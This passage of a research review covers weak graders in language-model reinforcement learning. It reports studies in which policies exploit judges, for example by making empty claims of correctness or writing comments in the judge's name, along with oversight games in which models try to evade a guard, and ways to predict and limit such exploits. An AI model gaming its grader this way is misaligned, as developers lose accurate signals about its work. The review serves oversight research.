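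Engels and colleagues are pessimistic about overseeing a system 400 points stronger than the original overseer. They estimate success rates from 9.4% in Wargames to 51.7% in Debate, where guessing gives 50%. These estimates assume the best possible number of nested steps, in which each model that passes oversight helps oversee a stronger one. If both slopes are 1 and the Guard would have a 400-point advantage over an equally able Houdini, one step succeeds half the time against a Houdini 400 points stronger. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 points raises the success rate to 58%, since each step succeeds 76% of the time and both must succeed. Without the built-in advantage, using two steps instead of one lowers the success rate from 9% to 6%.

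The most and least capable models tested were only 274 Arena points apart, so the 400-point figures extrapolate the fitted lines beyond any observed gap. The Houdinis also acted on instructions to evade oversight, whereas a policy trained on a grader's rewards may have no such aim and can still drift into answers that the grader wrongly accepts. Losing these games is therefore a different failure from being exploited in training.

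### Smaller judges in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained Qwen3 policies of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to write stories, a task without right answers. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and in some runs the judge was clearly smaller than the policy. The policy wrote two stories for each prompt and learned to favour the one the judge preferred. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold standard and had also labelled the judges' training data.

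With a 4B judge that reasoned before its verdict, the 8B policy's gold rating peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy's at about step 320. The two smaller policies peaked at around step 460, near the end of the recorded runs. The gap account implies this pattern. But with a 4B judge that gave its verdict immediately, the 8B policy was still close to its best at step 450 and reached the highest rating of any combination in the study, even though the difference in size was the same.

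Accuracy on human-written stories also didn't identify the better judge. At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model on these stories more often than the immediate judges did, but the immediate judges led to a higher peak in seven of eight comparisons. If a grader's quality decides the outcome, it must be its quality on the stories the policy comes to write, which a test on human-written stories doesn't measure.

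Raychev and colleagues ran each combination only once. Their gold model also gave immediate verdicts, so it may have favoured policies trained by similar judges. When they asked a different large model to compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from the immediate judges' policies 42 times, which is no clear preference. They changed judge size only with a 4B policy and policy size only with a 4B judge, so they did not test every combination of judge and policy size.

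### What a decisive experiment needs

A better test would include judges that are clearly worse at the task than the policy, preferably from the same model family so that differences in style don't interfere. It would also need pairs of judges with the same AUC on a policy's answers but different skill at the task. If the policy exploited the less skilled judge of each pair sooner, the capability gap would matter beyond its effect on AUC. Adding random noise to a strong judge's scores would be an easy way to match AUC, but it would not reproduce a weak judge's consistent errors.

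The experiment needs several policy sizes because two can't show whether exploitation speeds up once the capability gap is large enough. Each policy should also improve substantially when trained on true rewards, which Wang's smaller policy did not. Otherwise, flat accuracy under a judge is uninformative. The task should be hard enough to leave room for this improvement, and the judges' initial false-positive rates should be low enough for differences in depth to show.

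At the scale of Wang's experiment, this would take little compute. One further combination with the 0.5B policy and four runs took between 2.5 and 4.4 hours on a single A100 graphics processor, so 30 of them would take about 75 to 130 hours. Larger policies and harder problems would require more.

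## Experiments that trace grader errors into the trained model

An AUC weights all of a grader's errors equally, although some may affect the policy far more than others. Two studies traced particular errors from the grader into the policy. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained models to answer factual questions or abstain, and asked which of the grader's verdicts changed the models' behaviour on new questions. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured a judge's errors before training and predicted which error the policy would exploit first.

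In their 814 main runs, Yue and Vance used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 750 trivia questions per run. The model earned 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know", so answering raised its expected reward only if the grader would accept the answer more than half the time. The graders included an answer key and five open judges with 8 to 13 billion parameters. The judges saw the question and the model's answer but no reference answer. They were about as large as the models they graded and not clearly weaker. On one dataset, a judge based on Qwen3.5-9B could itself correctly answer at least two-thirds of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer.

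At their usual threshold, most of the judges accepted so many wrong answers that the policies barely learned to abstain, so Yue and Vance made the judges stricter. In the strictest setting, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained policy's answers. About 83% of Llama's answers were right on the main dataset, so a judge that accepts 35% must reject at least 58% of the right ones (1 − 35/83). Strict judges differ in which right answers they reject.

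### Errors about single answers

When a judge accepts a wrong answer, the policy tends to learn it for that question only. On training questions, judges accepted their own policies' wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over.

The result was even clearer with an artificial grader that accepted an arbitrary but fixed 35% of all wrong answers. After the policy was trained, this grader accepted 83% to 85% of its wrong answers to training questions, but only 35% to 36% of its wrong answers to new ones, the rate expected by chance. The policy had memorized answers that earned a reward, and the grader's errors followed no rule that it could apply to new questions.

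Errors that followed a visible pattern carried over much further. Yue and Vance divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions:

| Grader's error | Share of the effect that carries over |
|---|---|
| Accepts an arbitrary set of wrong answers | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers to a random half of the questions of each type | 0.04 |
| Accepts wrong answers that other judges reject | 0.09 |
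| Rejects right answers because it is a strict judge | 0.17–0.27 |
| Accepts wrong answers if they are long | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers to certain types of question | 0.77–0.87 |

These policies carried an error over to new questions only if something in the question or the answer indicated where the grader made that error, much as a linear student learns only the errors it can represent. Whether the grader wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected answers seems to matter less. Yue and Vance tested whether wrongful rejections carry over more than wrongful acceptances and found no clear difference.

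A grader's knowledge about individual answers carried over to new questions just as poorly. As a baseline, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each new question from the untrained policy and had it abstain where the answers agreed least, at the same rate as the trained policy. The policy trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this baseline on a 100-point scale. The policy trained with Claude Sonnet 5.5, a much stronger judge, scored 0.3 points above it, a difference indistinguishable from zero. Yue and Vance estimate that the best graders' knowledge corrected about one in a hundred answers to new questions.

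A weak grader's ignorance of particular facts may therefore do little harm beyond the training questions. But factual recall is an extreme case, because learning one country's capital doesn't help with another's, whereas a better way of solving one mathematics problem works on many. The result also depends on a fairly strong KL penalty. Without it, between 22% and 94% of the policies' answers to new questions changed, and in two Llama runs with a lenient judge, accuracy fell by half.

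### Twelve verdicts about capitals

The judges' most damaging errors were on questions about the capitals of former states such as Yugoslavia. In the training data, Yue and Vance noticed that strict judges often rejected correct answers to these questions. They then wrote new questions about the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones. Before training, Llama correctly named the capitals of 187 former states and all 65 present-day ones.

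After training with one of four judges at the strictest setting, Llama answered "I don't know" for 89% to 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, but for only 1% to 6% of the present-day ones. Qwen abstained on 53% to 82% of the former-state capitals. Strictness alone explains part of this. When trained with an answer key that also rejected right answers at random, often enough to produce the same overall abstention rate, Llama abstained on about half of the former-state capitals and Qwen on about a fifth.

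To isolate the cause, Yue and Vance built graders that copied a judge's rejections on the training questions, and changed only the verdicts on former-state capitals. The 750 training questions included twelve of these that the policy answered correctly. The table shows how many former-state capitals the policy then refused on new questions:

| Right answers rejected, out of 12 | Llama, strict grader | Qwen, strict grader | Llama, lenient grader |
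|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31% | 15% | 5% |
| 4 | 85% | 41% | not tested |
| 8 | 91% | 81% | not tested |
| 12 | 97% | 76% | 90% |

The lenient grader accepted about as many answers as the answer key did. When the model was trained with this grader, changing the verdicts on 1.6% of the training questions raised refusal across the whole category from 5% to 90%. Each figure in the last column is the average of three runs. The lowest run with all twelve rejected was at 79%, compared with 13% for the highest run with none rejected.

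This mechanism doesn't require the policy to believe its answers are wrong. "I don't know" earns half a point more than a rejected answer, so training makes "I don't know" more likely. The policy can recognize questions about the capitals of former states, and it applies what it learned from the twelve to the rest.

The usual measures would not reveal the loss. With the lenient grader, the policy abstained on 8% of ordinary new questions when all twelve answers were accepted and on 6% when all were rejected. At the same rate of abstention, even policies trained with strict judges refused no more known answers overall than policies trained with random rejections, though they refused different ones.

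Another category disappeared besides former-state capitals. On new questions asking which country a place is in, policies trained with strict judges refused to answer 83% of those that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. Policies trained with random rejections of similar strictness refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%.

The effect is less reliable when real judges are more lenient. When each judge accepted as many answers as the answer key, Llama refused 42% and 38% of the questions about former-state capitals with two of the judges, but 3% and 7% with the other two. With one judge, the refusal rate ranged from 10% to 68% across runs. Yue and Vance also looked for the same pattern in open-ended requests, but the judges' rejections of harmless answers were not concentrated in any category, so the task could not test whether such errors carry over to the trained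 model.

### Policies more extreme than their judges

A policy can refuse answers that its own judge would have accepted. At the strictest setting, Llama refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that the judge accepted. It also kept giving answers that the judge rejected. When Llama was right, the OLMo-2 judge rejected 84% of its answers for former states and 46% for present-day ones. The policy trained with this judge refused 89% for former states and 5% for present-day ones, a much wider gap than the judge's.

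The reward may explain this if the policy can distinguish questions about former states from those about present-day states, but can't predict which answers within each group the judge will accept. Answering would then give an average reward of 0.16 for former states and 0.54 for present-day ones, while "I don't know" always gives 0.5. The best policy would refuse every question about former states and answer every question about present-day ones. However, Yue and Vance tested a rule based on expected reward, and it did not explain the differences between judges. The Qwen policy also usually refused fewer former-state capitals than its judge rejected.

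Adding judges did not solve the problem. A majority vote of all five separated right answers from wrong ones better than the individual judges did, but the judges tended to reject the same right answers, much as Zhou's judges tended to accept the same wrong ones. At the strictest setting, the majority rejected ten or eleven of the twelve training answers, and the policies refused to answer 85% (Qwen) and 95% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals.

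The panel's better discrimination could still have helped. A more lenient panel would have rejected as many wrong answers as a single judge at a moderate setting, while rejecting only two to four of the twelve. Yue and Vance didn't train a policy with this more lenient panel.

### Knowledge behind the refusals

The policies could still produce most of the capitals they had refused to give. When Yue and Vance blocked the words "I don't know" during generation, Llama gave the right capital for 95% of the former states where it had refused to answer, and Qwen for 90%. Most of these answers were the same as before training.

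The damage was therefore mostly to the policy's tendency to answer. This is easier to repair than lost knowledge, but a developer has to notice it first.

More widespread errors can also make a model lose knowledge. On one dataset, the grader was a simple text match against an answer key, and it rejected more than a third of the right answers, across all kinds of question. Four of six Qwen runs trained with this grader ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. When forced to answer, these policies were right on 4% of new questions, compared with 26% for the untrained model. So an answer key can be a worse grader than a model no more capable than the policy.

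### Rewarding the model's own majority vote

If little of a grader's knowledge transfers to new questions, a grader with no extra knowledge might work as well. Yue and Vance tested this by sampling 32 answers from the untrained policy for each training question. If at least 20 agreed, they used that answer as the key, whether or not it was true. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know."

Across six combinations of policy and dataset, this vote did almost as well as the real answer key, differing by an average of 0.2 points on the 100-point scale. It also preserved most of the category that strict judges had removed. Qwen refused 9% of the former-state capitals it had known, and Llama refused 11%. The control shows that most of the benefit of training with the answer key came from teaching the policy to act on its own uncertainty.

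However, a vote can't correct mistakes that the model makes consistently. In one of the six combinations, answers on which 20 to 25 of the 32 samples agreed were right only 47% of the time. The vote rewarded these answers anyway, and the policy ended up 3.4 points below the one trained on the answer key. A threshold of 27 would have avoided the loss, but choosing it requires true labels, and estimates from 100 labelled questions varied widely. Training with better graders also gave higher scores than training with the vote, by 2.0 points for Sonnet and 3.1 points for a judge that saw the reference answer.

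### Wrong answers that pay on many prompts

Yue and Vance's strict judges mainly caused harm by rejecting right answers. Exploitation requires a grader that accepts wrong ones, and the pattern of these errors also matters more than their number. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted errors in an otherwise perfect grader for decimal arithmetic and trained models of 1.7 and 7 billion parameters. Moderate random errors mostly delayed learning. Consistently rejecting right answers in a certain format had the same effect, because the models learned to avoid that format.

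A grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen word did lasting harm to the policy, and the amount of harm depended on the word. With "Certainly", the policy mostly reasoned correctly and put the word at the front, but its accuracy levelled off early because almost every answer earned the full reward. With "python", it wrote something that looked like code and made up the result. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, reports a final accuracy of 64.3% with "Certainly" and a fall from 85.6% to 0.6% with "python". "Python" did more damage because it encouraged a way of answering that conflicted with getting the sum right.

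Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, show why it matters how many prompts share an error. Suppose the grader accepts a share V of the policy's answers, and the policy gives a certain wrong answer equally often on every prompt. Where the grader accepts this answer, its reward is 1 − V above average. Where the grader rejects it, the reward is V below average. If the grader accepts it on a share u of the prompts, the average push is

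u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V

With V = 0.5, a wrong answer that the grader rewards on 90% of prompts gets a push of +0.4, and one that it rewards on 10% gets −0.4. As the policy improves, V rises, so training may first favour a wrong answer and later suppress it. This simple version assumes that an update on one prompt affects all the others equally.

Li and colleagues tested the idea on a model with about 100,000 parameters that multiplied single digits. The grader accepted exactly one wrong answer per prompt, so its false-positive rate stayed constant. At the start, about 13% of rewarded answers were wrong. When each prompt had its own accepted wrong answer, training reduced this share to 2.5%, and accuracy reached 97%. When all prompts shared the same accepted wrong answer, the share of rewarded answers that were wrong averaged 16%, and accuracy was 84%.

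Individual runs varied widely around these averages, and some wrong answers that became less common at lower learning rates became more common at higher ones. But whenever training converged, widely shared wrong answers ended up more common than isolated ones. This gap disappeared when Li and colleagues gave every prompt its own copy of the model, which confirms that sharing parameters across prompts caused it.

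### Exposure

A wrong answer that would earn reward on many prompts is still harmless if the policy never writes it. Lyu and colleagues define a pattern's exposure as how often the starting policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers per training step gives the expected number of rewards the pattern earns per step at the start of training.

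Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step, and the judge wrongly accepts two patterns:

| | Policy produces it | Judge accepts it | Expected rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern A | 2% | 0.61 | 256 × 0.02 × 0.61 = 3.1 |
| Pattern B | 1% | 0.90 | 256 × 0.01 × 0.90 = 2.3 |

Pattern B fools the judge more easily, but pattern A earns more rewards at first, so exposure predicts that the policy will exploit pattern A first.

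Lyu and colleagues tested 14 such patterns. None contained real mathematical work; some were meaningless text, and others contained only a claim to be correct or an attempt to influence the grader's verdict. The policy was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained on mathematics problems for 300 steps. The seven judges ranged from 0.5 to 35 billion parameters. They were not clearly weak supervisors, because they were given the reference answer and only had to compare the policy's answer with it. The six that Lyu and colleagues measured had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 to 0.99 on the policy's ordinary answers.

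Only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 answers contained one of these patterns, too few for exploitation to begin in a run of this length. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns to a short round of fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and they rotated these shares between runs so that a pattern's frequency did not depend on how often judges accepted it.

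The policy exploited at least one pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure. That pattern had the highest false-positive rate in only six runs and was the most frequent in only two. In five runs it was neither.

Exposure has a smaller advantage over the false-positive rate in predicting whether the policy will exploit a given pattern at all. An exploited pattern scored higher than an unexploited one with probability 0.974 on exposure and 0.937 on the false-positive rate. Testing the judge alone could therefore reveal much of the risk, at least when fine-tuning had made every pattern fairly common.

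A judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit it, as Huang and colleagues had already found with two of these judges. On hard problems, the policy exploited the judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but exploited the judge with a balanced accuracy of 0.933 in only one of three. Each run with one judge was paired with a run with the other that started from the same policy, so the difference came from which patterns the judges accepted. Even the largest judge, with more than 20 times as many parameters as the policy, accepted one of the patterns on 85% of problems.

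Exposure also predicted when exploitation would begin. Doubling exposure roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, as expected if a pattern needs a certain number of rewards before it spreads. Under the fitted relation, exploitation would begin at about step 88 for pattern A and about step 119 for pattern B.

Because the patterns made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, Lyu and colleagues added six runs with only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. In each run, one pattern was more frequent, but the judge accepted the other more often. Exposure correctly predicted which pattern was exploited first in all six runs. The acceptance rates in the illustration come from two of these runs, where pattern A's measured frequency was 2.1% or 2.2% and pattern B's was 0.4% or 0.6%.

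In three of the four runs where the first pattern to win had the lower acceptance rate, the other pattern had replaced it by step 300. This fits the theory of reward maximization, in which the starting probabilities matter early on but the pattern with the highest reward eventually wins. Exposure therefore predicts the first exploit, but a developer also needs the acceptance rates to predict which one the model will use at the end of training.

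### Why exploitation appeared only on hard prompts

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the original policy solved once or twice in eight attempts. None occurred in the 12 runs on problems it solved five to seven times in eight, even for patterns with much higher exposure than some that took over on the hard problems.

GRPO's comparison within each group explains much of this, because an accepted answer counts for more when the judge rejects most of the others. If the judge accepts a share q of the eight answers in a group, each accepted answer receives

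√(7(1 − q)/(8q))

On a hard problem, an empty claim of correctness may be the only one of the eight answers the judge accepts, in which case it gets a push of 2.5. If the judge accepts six answers, each gets a push of only 0.5. The same false positive therefore has about five times the effect when honest answers rarely earn a reward.

A pattern also has to earn more than the average answer. If the judge accepts it with probability f, its average push is approximately (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), apart from a constant factor. The vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of answers on hard problems and 65% on easy ones, which gives the following values with the factor included:

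| | Hard problems | Easy problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern A, accepted at 0.61 | 0.96 | −0.08 |
| Pattern B, accepted at 0.90 | 1.64 | 0.49 |

On easy problems, training slightly discourages pattern A because ordinary answers earn more reward. The same formula explains why pattern B can take over later. Once pattern A fills most of a group, the average reward approaches 0.61, so training stops favoring pattern A, while pattern B still earns more than average.

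Lyu and colleagues multiplied the average push by the pattern's starting frequency. Apart from the division by the standard deviation, this product is the quantity that governs policy gradient in Shang and colleagues' analysis. It predicted exploitation slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974 on the measure above), mainly because it was low for patterns on easy problems. The hard and easy problems also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

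This is a problem for scalable oversight, because developers who use a weaker grader because they have no better one are likely to be training on hard tasks, where right answers are rare and false positives matter most.

### Checking a grader before training

These findings suggest that a developer should fix the errors the policy is most likely to reproduce. Li and colleagues compared two repairs that removed the same number of wrongly accepted answers. The first removed a wrong answer shared by all prompts, and the second removed wrong answers specific to each prompt. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the first repair at one learning rate and 38 points higher at another.

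Fixing one grader error may only delay exploitation. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues used a rule to reject one pattern and predicted which pattern the policy would exploit instead. Predictions based on exposure were correct in three runs, and those based on the false-positive rate in none. In the two runs where the rule blocked the pattern the policy had originally exploited, the policy exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than before.

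To find wrongful rejections, Yue and Vance recommend having the judge score answers that the untrained policy gives consistently, then counting how many the judge rejects in each category. This needs no true labels, and for their policies it ranked the question types in nearly the same order as a count based on known right answers. But the developer has to choose the right categories. Judges rejected only 18% of Llama's confident right answers about capitals, the lowest share of ten question types, because most of the questions concerned familiar countries. That low overall share hid the loss on questions about former states.

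Measuring exposure requires a list of possible exploits, which is much easier to write for empty claims of correctness than for ordinary mistakes. Most of the errors that fooled Wang's judges were wrong plans for solving a problem, which can't be identified by searching for a fixed phrase. Someone has to recognize such errors before measuring how often a judge accepts them, and a supervisor weaker than the policy may be unable to do so.

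## Rewarding only the tasks a weak grader judges reliably

A developer whose grader fails mainly on hard tasks could stop using it on those tasks. The policy would then earn rewards only on tasks where the developer knows the grader is usually right. Any improvement on the other tasks would have to come from generalization.

Suppose a weak grader gives one verdict on each of 1,000 tasks, and is right on 98% of the 600 easy tasks and 60% of the 400 hard ones. It then gives 12 + 160 = 172 wrong verdicts. Training only on the easy tasks leaves 12 wrong verdicts in 600, which cuts the error rate from 17.2% to 2%. But it also discards 240 correct verdicts and gives the policy no training signal on the hard tasks. Whether dropping the hard tasks is worthwhile depends on how much of what the policy learns on easy tasks carries over to hard ones, and on how much harm the 160 wrong verdicts would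 have done.

### From easy tasks to hard ones

The early evidence for carry-over was encouraging. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested models on hard questions after training them on either easy or hard ones. Their measure resembles PGR but starts from the untrained model's score:

supervision gap recovered = (easy-trained score − untrained score) / (hard-trained score − untrained score)

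If a model answers 50% of hard questions correctly without training, 58% after training on easy questions and 60% after training on hard ones, then training on easy questions achieves 80% of the improvement that training on hard ones does. Llama-2-70B achieved 70% to 100% of that improvement on science, trivia and mathematics questions with eight or ten solved easy questions in its prompt. The result held for all six human measures of difficulty used to separate easy questions from hard ones.

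All the labels in this comparison were correct, so it tested carry-over from easy to hard questions without a weak supervisor. Hase and colleagues then added labelling errors, twice as many on hard questions as on easy ones. When 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong, training on easy questions gave better results on hard questions than training on hard questions did. The imaginary grader's error rates, 2% and 40%, differ much more. But the benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, the recovery was 74% after training on eighth-grade examples and 57% after third-grade ones. Since ten examples can hardly teach a new skill, the researchers think the easy questions brought out knowledge the model already had.

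Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, asked whether the grader's skill carries over too. They trained reward models on the three easier levels of a set of competition mathematics problems, then used them to score solutions at all five levels. The labels were again true, and in reinforcement learning the reward model and the policy both had 7 billion parameters. One set of runs gave these accuracies:

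| Reinforcement learning | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 12.2% |
| On easy problems, rewarding right final answers | 42.0% | 14.1% |
| On all problems, adding the reward model's scores | 45.4% | 14.9% |

Most of the gain was on easy problems. Judging from the percentages, the test had about 262 hard problems, and the best policy solved about seven more of them than before. With better initial training data, the gain was about three problems. Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop training by checking accuracy on problems from all five levels, which a developer without answers to the hard ones could not do. With another training method, accuracy on hard problems rose from 14.9% to 16.0% after training on easy problems alone, but fell to 10.7% after training on both easy and hard problems. The reward models were more useful for selecting among finished answers.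 One trained only on introductory programming problems raised the share of interview-level problems solved from 3.3% to 10.7% by choosing the best of 16 programs from a 34-billion-parameter model.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six public benchmarks from the results of thousands of language models. Their statistical model gives a language model with ability θ a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−(θ − β))) of correctly answering a question of difficulty β, so a model has a 27% chance on a question one unit above its ability. They sorted each benchmark into ten equal groups by difficulty, fine-tuned seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on one group at a time and tested them on the other groups.

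Gains were largest on groups of similar difficulty and shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, sometimes until the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, models trained on the easiest group did well on neighbouring groups but quickly got worse on the harder half. These experiments used supervised fine-tuning, not reinforcement learning. In four of the benchmarks, each group had only about 75 to 130 questions, so some of the losses may come from overfitting.

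Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty barely matched their measure of difficulty for models. For example, the number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. A group of questions that are hard for people therefore includes many that are easy for models, which makes carry-over from easy to hard questions look better. For oversight, the relevant meaning of "hard" depends on where the grader fails. If the grader is a person, the human measures used by Hase and colleagues are more relevant. If it is a smaller language model, it probably fails on many of the questions that are also hard for the policy, so the less encouraging results are more relevant.

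Reinforcement learning seems to generalize better than fine-tuning when hard tasks are longer versions of easy ones. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) trained Qwen models on 802 simpler instances of procedural tasks such as planning. Every method except plain fine-tuning improved results on harder instances, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, generalized best. In *Language-based Trial and Error Falls Behind in the Era of Experience* (2026), a 3-billion-parameter model trained on Rubik's Cubes three rotations from solved also did well on cubes four and five rotations away. The rewards did not come from a weak grader in either study.

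### Tasks can also be too easy

A policy learns almost nothing from a task it has mastered. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) points out that a group of eight right answers gives no gradient. If a policy is right 98% of the time, 0.98⁸, or 85%, of its groups will be all correct. A grader that wrongly rejects 2% of right answers will reject at least one answer in 15% of these all-correct groups, and the differences in reward within those groups will come entirely from grading errors.

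Recent experiments fit this account. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model in AlfWorld, a text-based household simulation, and found that training on hard tasks beat training on easy ones by 8.7 points. Training on easy tasks and then hard ones usually did best, but selective reward rules this out. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared easy, medium and hard sets of 3,036 programming questions. The easy set gave quick early gains, but the medium set led to better results on medium and hard tests. The hard set did worse than the others on the programming benchmark, probably because the model solved too few of its questions to learn from them. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied a related method, in which a student trains on its own outputs under a teacher's guidance, and found that very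 easy and very hard training sets both generally did worse than a mixed one.

The most useful tasks are therefore the ones that the grader judges reliably but the policy still often gets wrong. There may be few of these when the grader is much weaker than the policy.

In coding experiments, *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that training on an easier dataset slowed reward hacking, made it rarer and preserved more of the performance gain. Doubling the training from 400 to 800 steps didn't change the result, so the easier data didn't just delay the hacking. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that policies exploited judges only on hard prompts.

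### Choosing tasks or filtering verdicts

The developer in the opening example chooses tasks before the policy answers them. A more convenient method is to let the grader judge everything and use only the verdicts it is confident about. Both methods discard unreliable verdicts, but the policy can influence only the second, because its answers affect how confident the grader is. If the grader is unsure about most of the policy's wrong answers but confidently approves a few, those few are the only wrong answers that are rewarded, and training makes them more common.

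Even so, a grader that is right on 98% of a fixed list of easy tasks at the start of training may become much less reliable on the same tasks later. The policy trained by Kenton and colleagues learned to write comments in the judge's name, a trick that works on almost any problem.

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, looked for where confidence filtering fails in safety training. Their main judge, Jev, is a commercial model that gives the probability that a reply is harmful. It is specialized for judging and not clearly weaker than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter policies it trained. A verdict counts as confident if Jev gives either answer a probability of at least 0.93, and a stronger judge can review the rest. On human-labeled replies, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful ones and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut the confident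 misses from 11.2% of harmful replies to 1.9%, but would have sent 63% of all replies to the stronger judge.

Lee and colleagues track how training changes both the number of harmful replies that the judge confidently passes and their share of all harmful replies. Suppose 200 of 1,000 replies are harmful at first and the judge confidently passes 20 of them. Later, 30 are harmful and it confidently passes 12. The number has fallen from 20 to 12, but the share has risen from 10% to 40%. When the reward was one minus the probability of harm, the number fell in all 11 runs, clearly in seven, and the share rose in most, according to a second safety model. When the reward was 1 for a probability of harm below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, the number rose in both runs.

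Using a stronger language model as the reviewer would not have caught most of the harmful replies that Jev missed. Human annotators found ten harmful replies from late in training that Jev had confidently passed. The stronger judge meant for doubtful cases caught none of the ten, and no other language model tested, including frontier models, caught more than one.

Instead of setting a threshold, a developer can use the grader's probability itself as the reward, so that doubtful verdicts count for less. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, used labelled answers to adjust a judge's probabilities so that about 80% of the answers it scored at 0.8 would be right. A 1.7-billion-parameter policy trained on this reward improved from 72.2% to 76.8% on a mathematics test, about the same as the 76.9% it reached with an answer key. The judge, which came from the researchers'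 own company, had 26 billion parameters, so the policy was supervised by a stronger model. When they trained the policy only on problems it mostly failed, it reached 74.1%, against 75.3% with the answer key, a difference that may be due to chance. The judge's calibration on ordinary problems did not carry over to these harder ones, where it gave an average probability of 0.28 although only 17% of the answers were right.

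Hard filtering can also discard too much. The survey *Checking the Checkers* describes experiments in which a policy trained on its own majority vote, with help from a verifier whose acceptances were right only 25% to 39% of the time. Weighting the votes with this verifier improved results in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, whereas filtering the votes with it made them worse. Another option, used in *CAMEL* (2026), is to have a judge with low confidence in its verdict write out its reasoning and decide again. None of these methods helps when the grader is confidently wrong.

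### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

Disagreement between several reward models is another possible warning of error. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) compares three ways of combining their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the average. With three reward models and a multiple of 2, the methods score some invented answers as follows:

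| Answer | Scores | Average | Lowest | Average − 2 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Wrong, misjudged by one model | 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| Wrong, misjudged by all three | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Averaging lets a single bad model raise a wrong answer above a right one. The two cautious methods prevent this, but no method helps when the models share the error.

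Experiments support caution, at least against errors that the models don't share. In a summarization task, *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (2024) found substantial overoptimization when the policy trained on an ensemble's average reward. An uncertainty penalty eliminated it, as judged by a separate reward model used as a proxy for the truth. The penalty may also have kept the policy from exploring good but unfamiliar answers, since the models disagree about those too.

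Judges often share errors, as those on Zhou's panel did. Llama-Guard-3, an open safety classifier, also missed half of the 30 cases that Jev confidently missed. If their errors had been independent, it would have missed about three. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which the verdicts of nine frontier judges carried about as much information as two independent votes.

### Wrongly rejecting and wrongly accepting

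Whether the developer should discard the hard tasks depends on the kind of errors the grader makes on them. Suppose the grader accepts right answers with probability t and wrong ones with probability f, and the policy is right with probability p. The expected reward of a right answer is (1 − p)(t − f) above the policy's average, so training favours right answers whenever t exceeds f. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for GRPO and calls t − f J. When J is positive, random errors slow learning but don't change its direction.

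If the grader in the opening example makes random errors equally often in both directions, J is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 on easy tasks and 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 on hard ones. The 400 hard tasks still teach something. Since policy gradient also weights this advantage by p, each task contributes p(1 − p)J. The total changes as the policy improves:

| Policy's accuracy | Push from 600 easy tasks | Push from 400 hard tasks |
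|---|---|---|
| 80% on easy tasks, 30% on hard | 92 | 17 |
| 99% on easy tasks, 30% on hard | 6 | 17 |

At first the easy tasks provide most of the training signal. Once the policy has mastered them, the hard tasks provide more, even though the grader gets 160 verdicts wrong. If the errors were random, the developer would lose training signal by leaving the hard tasks out.

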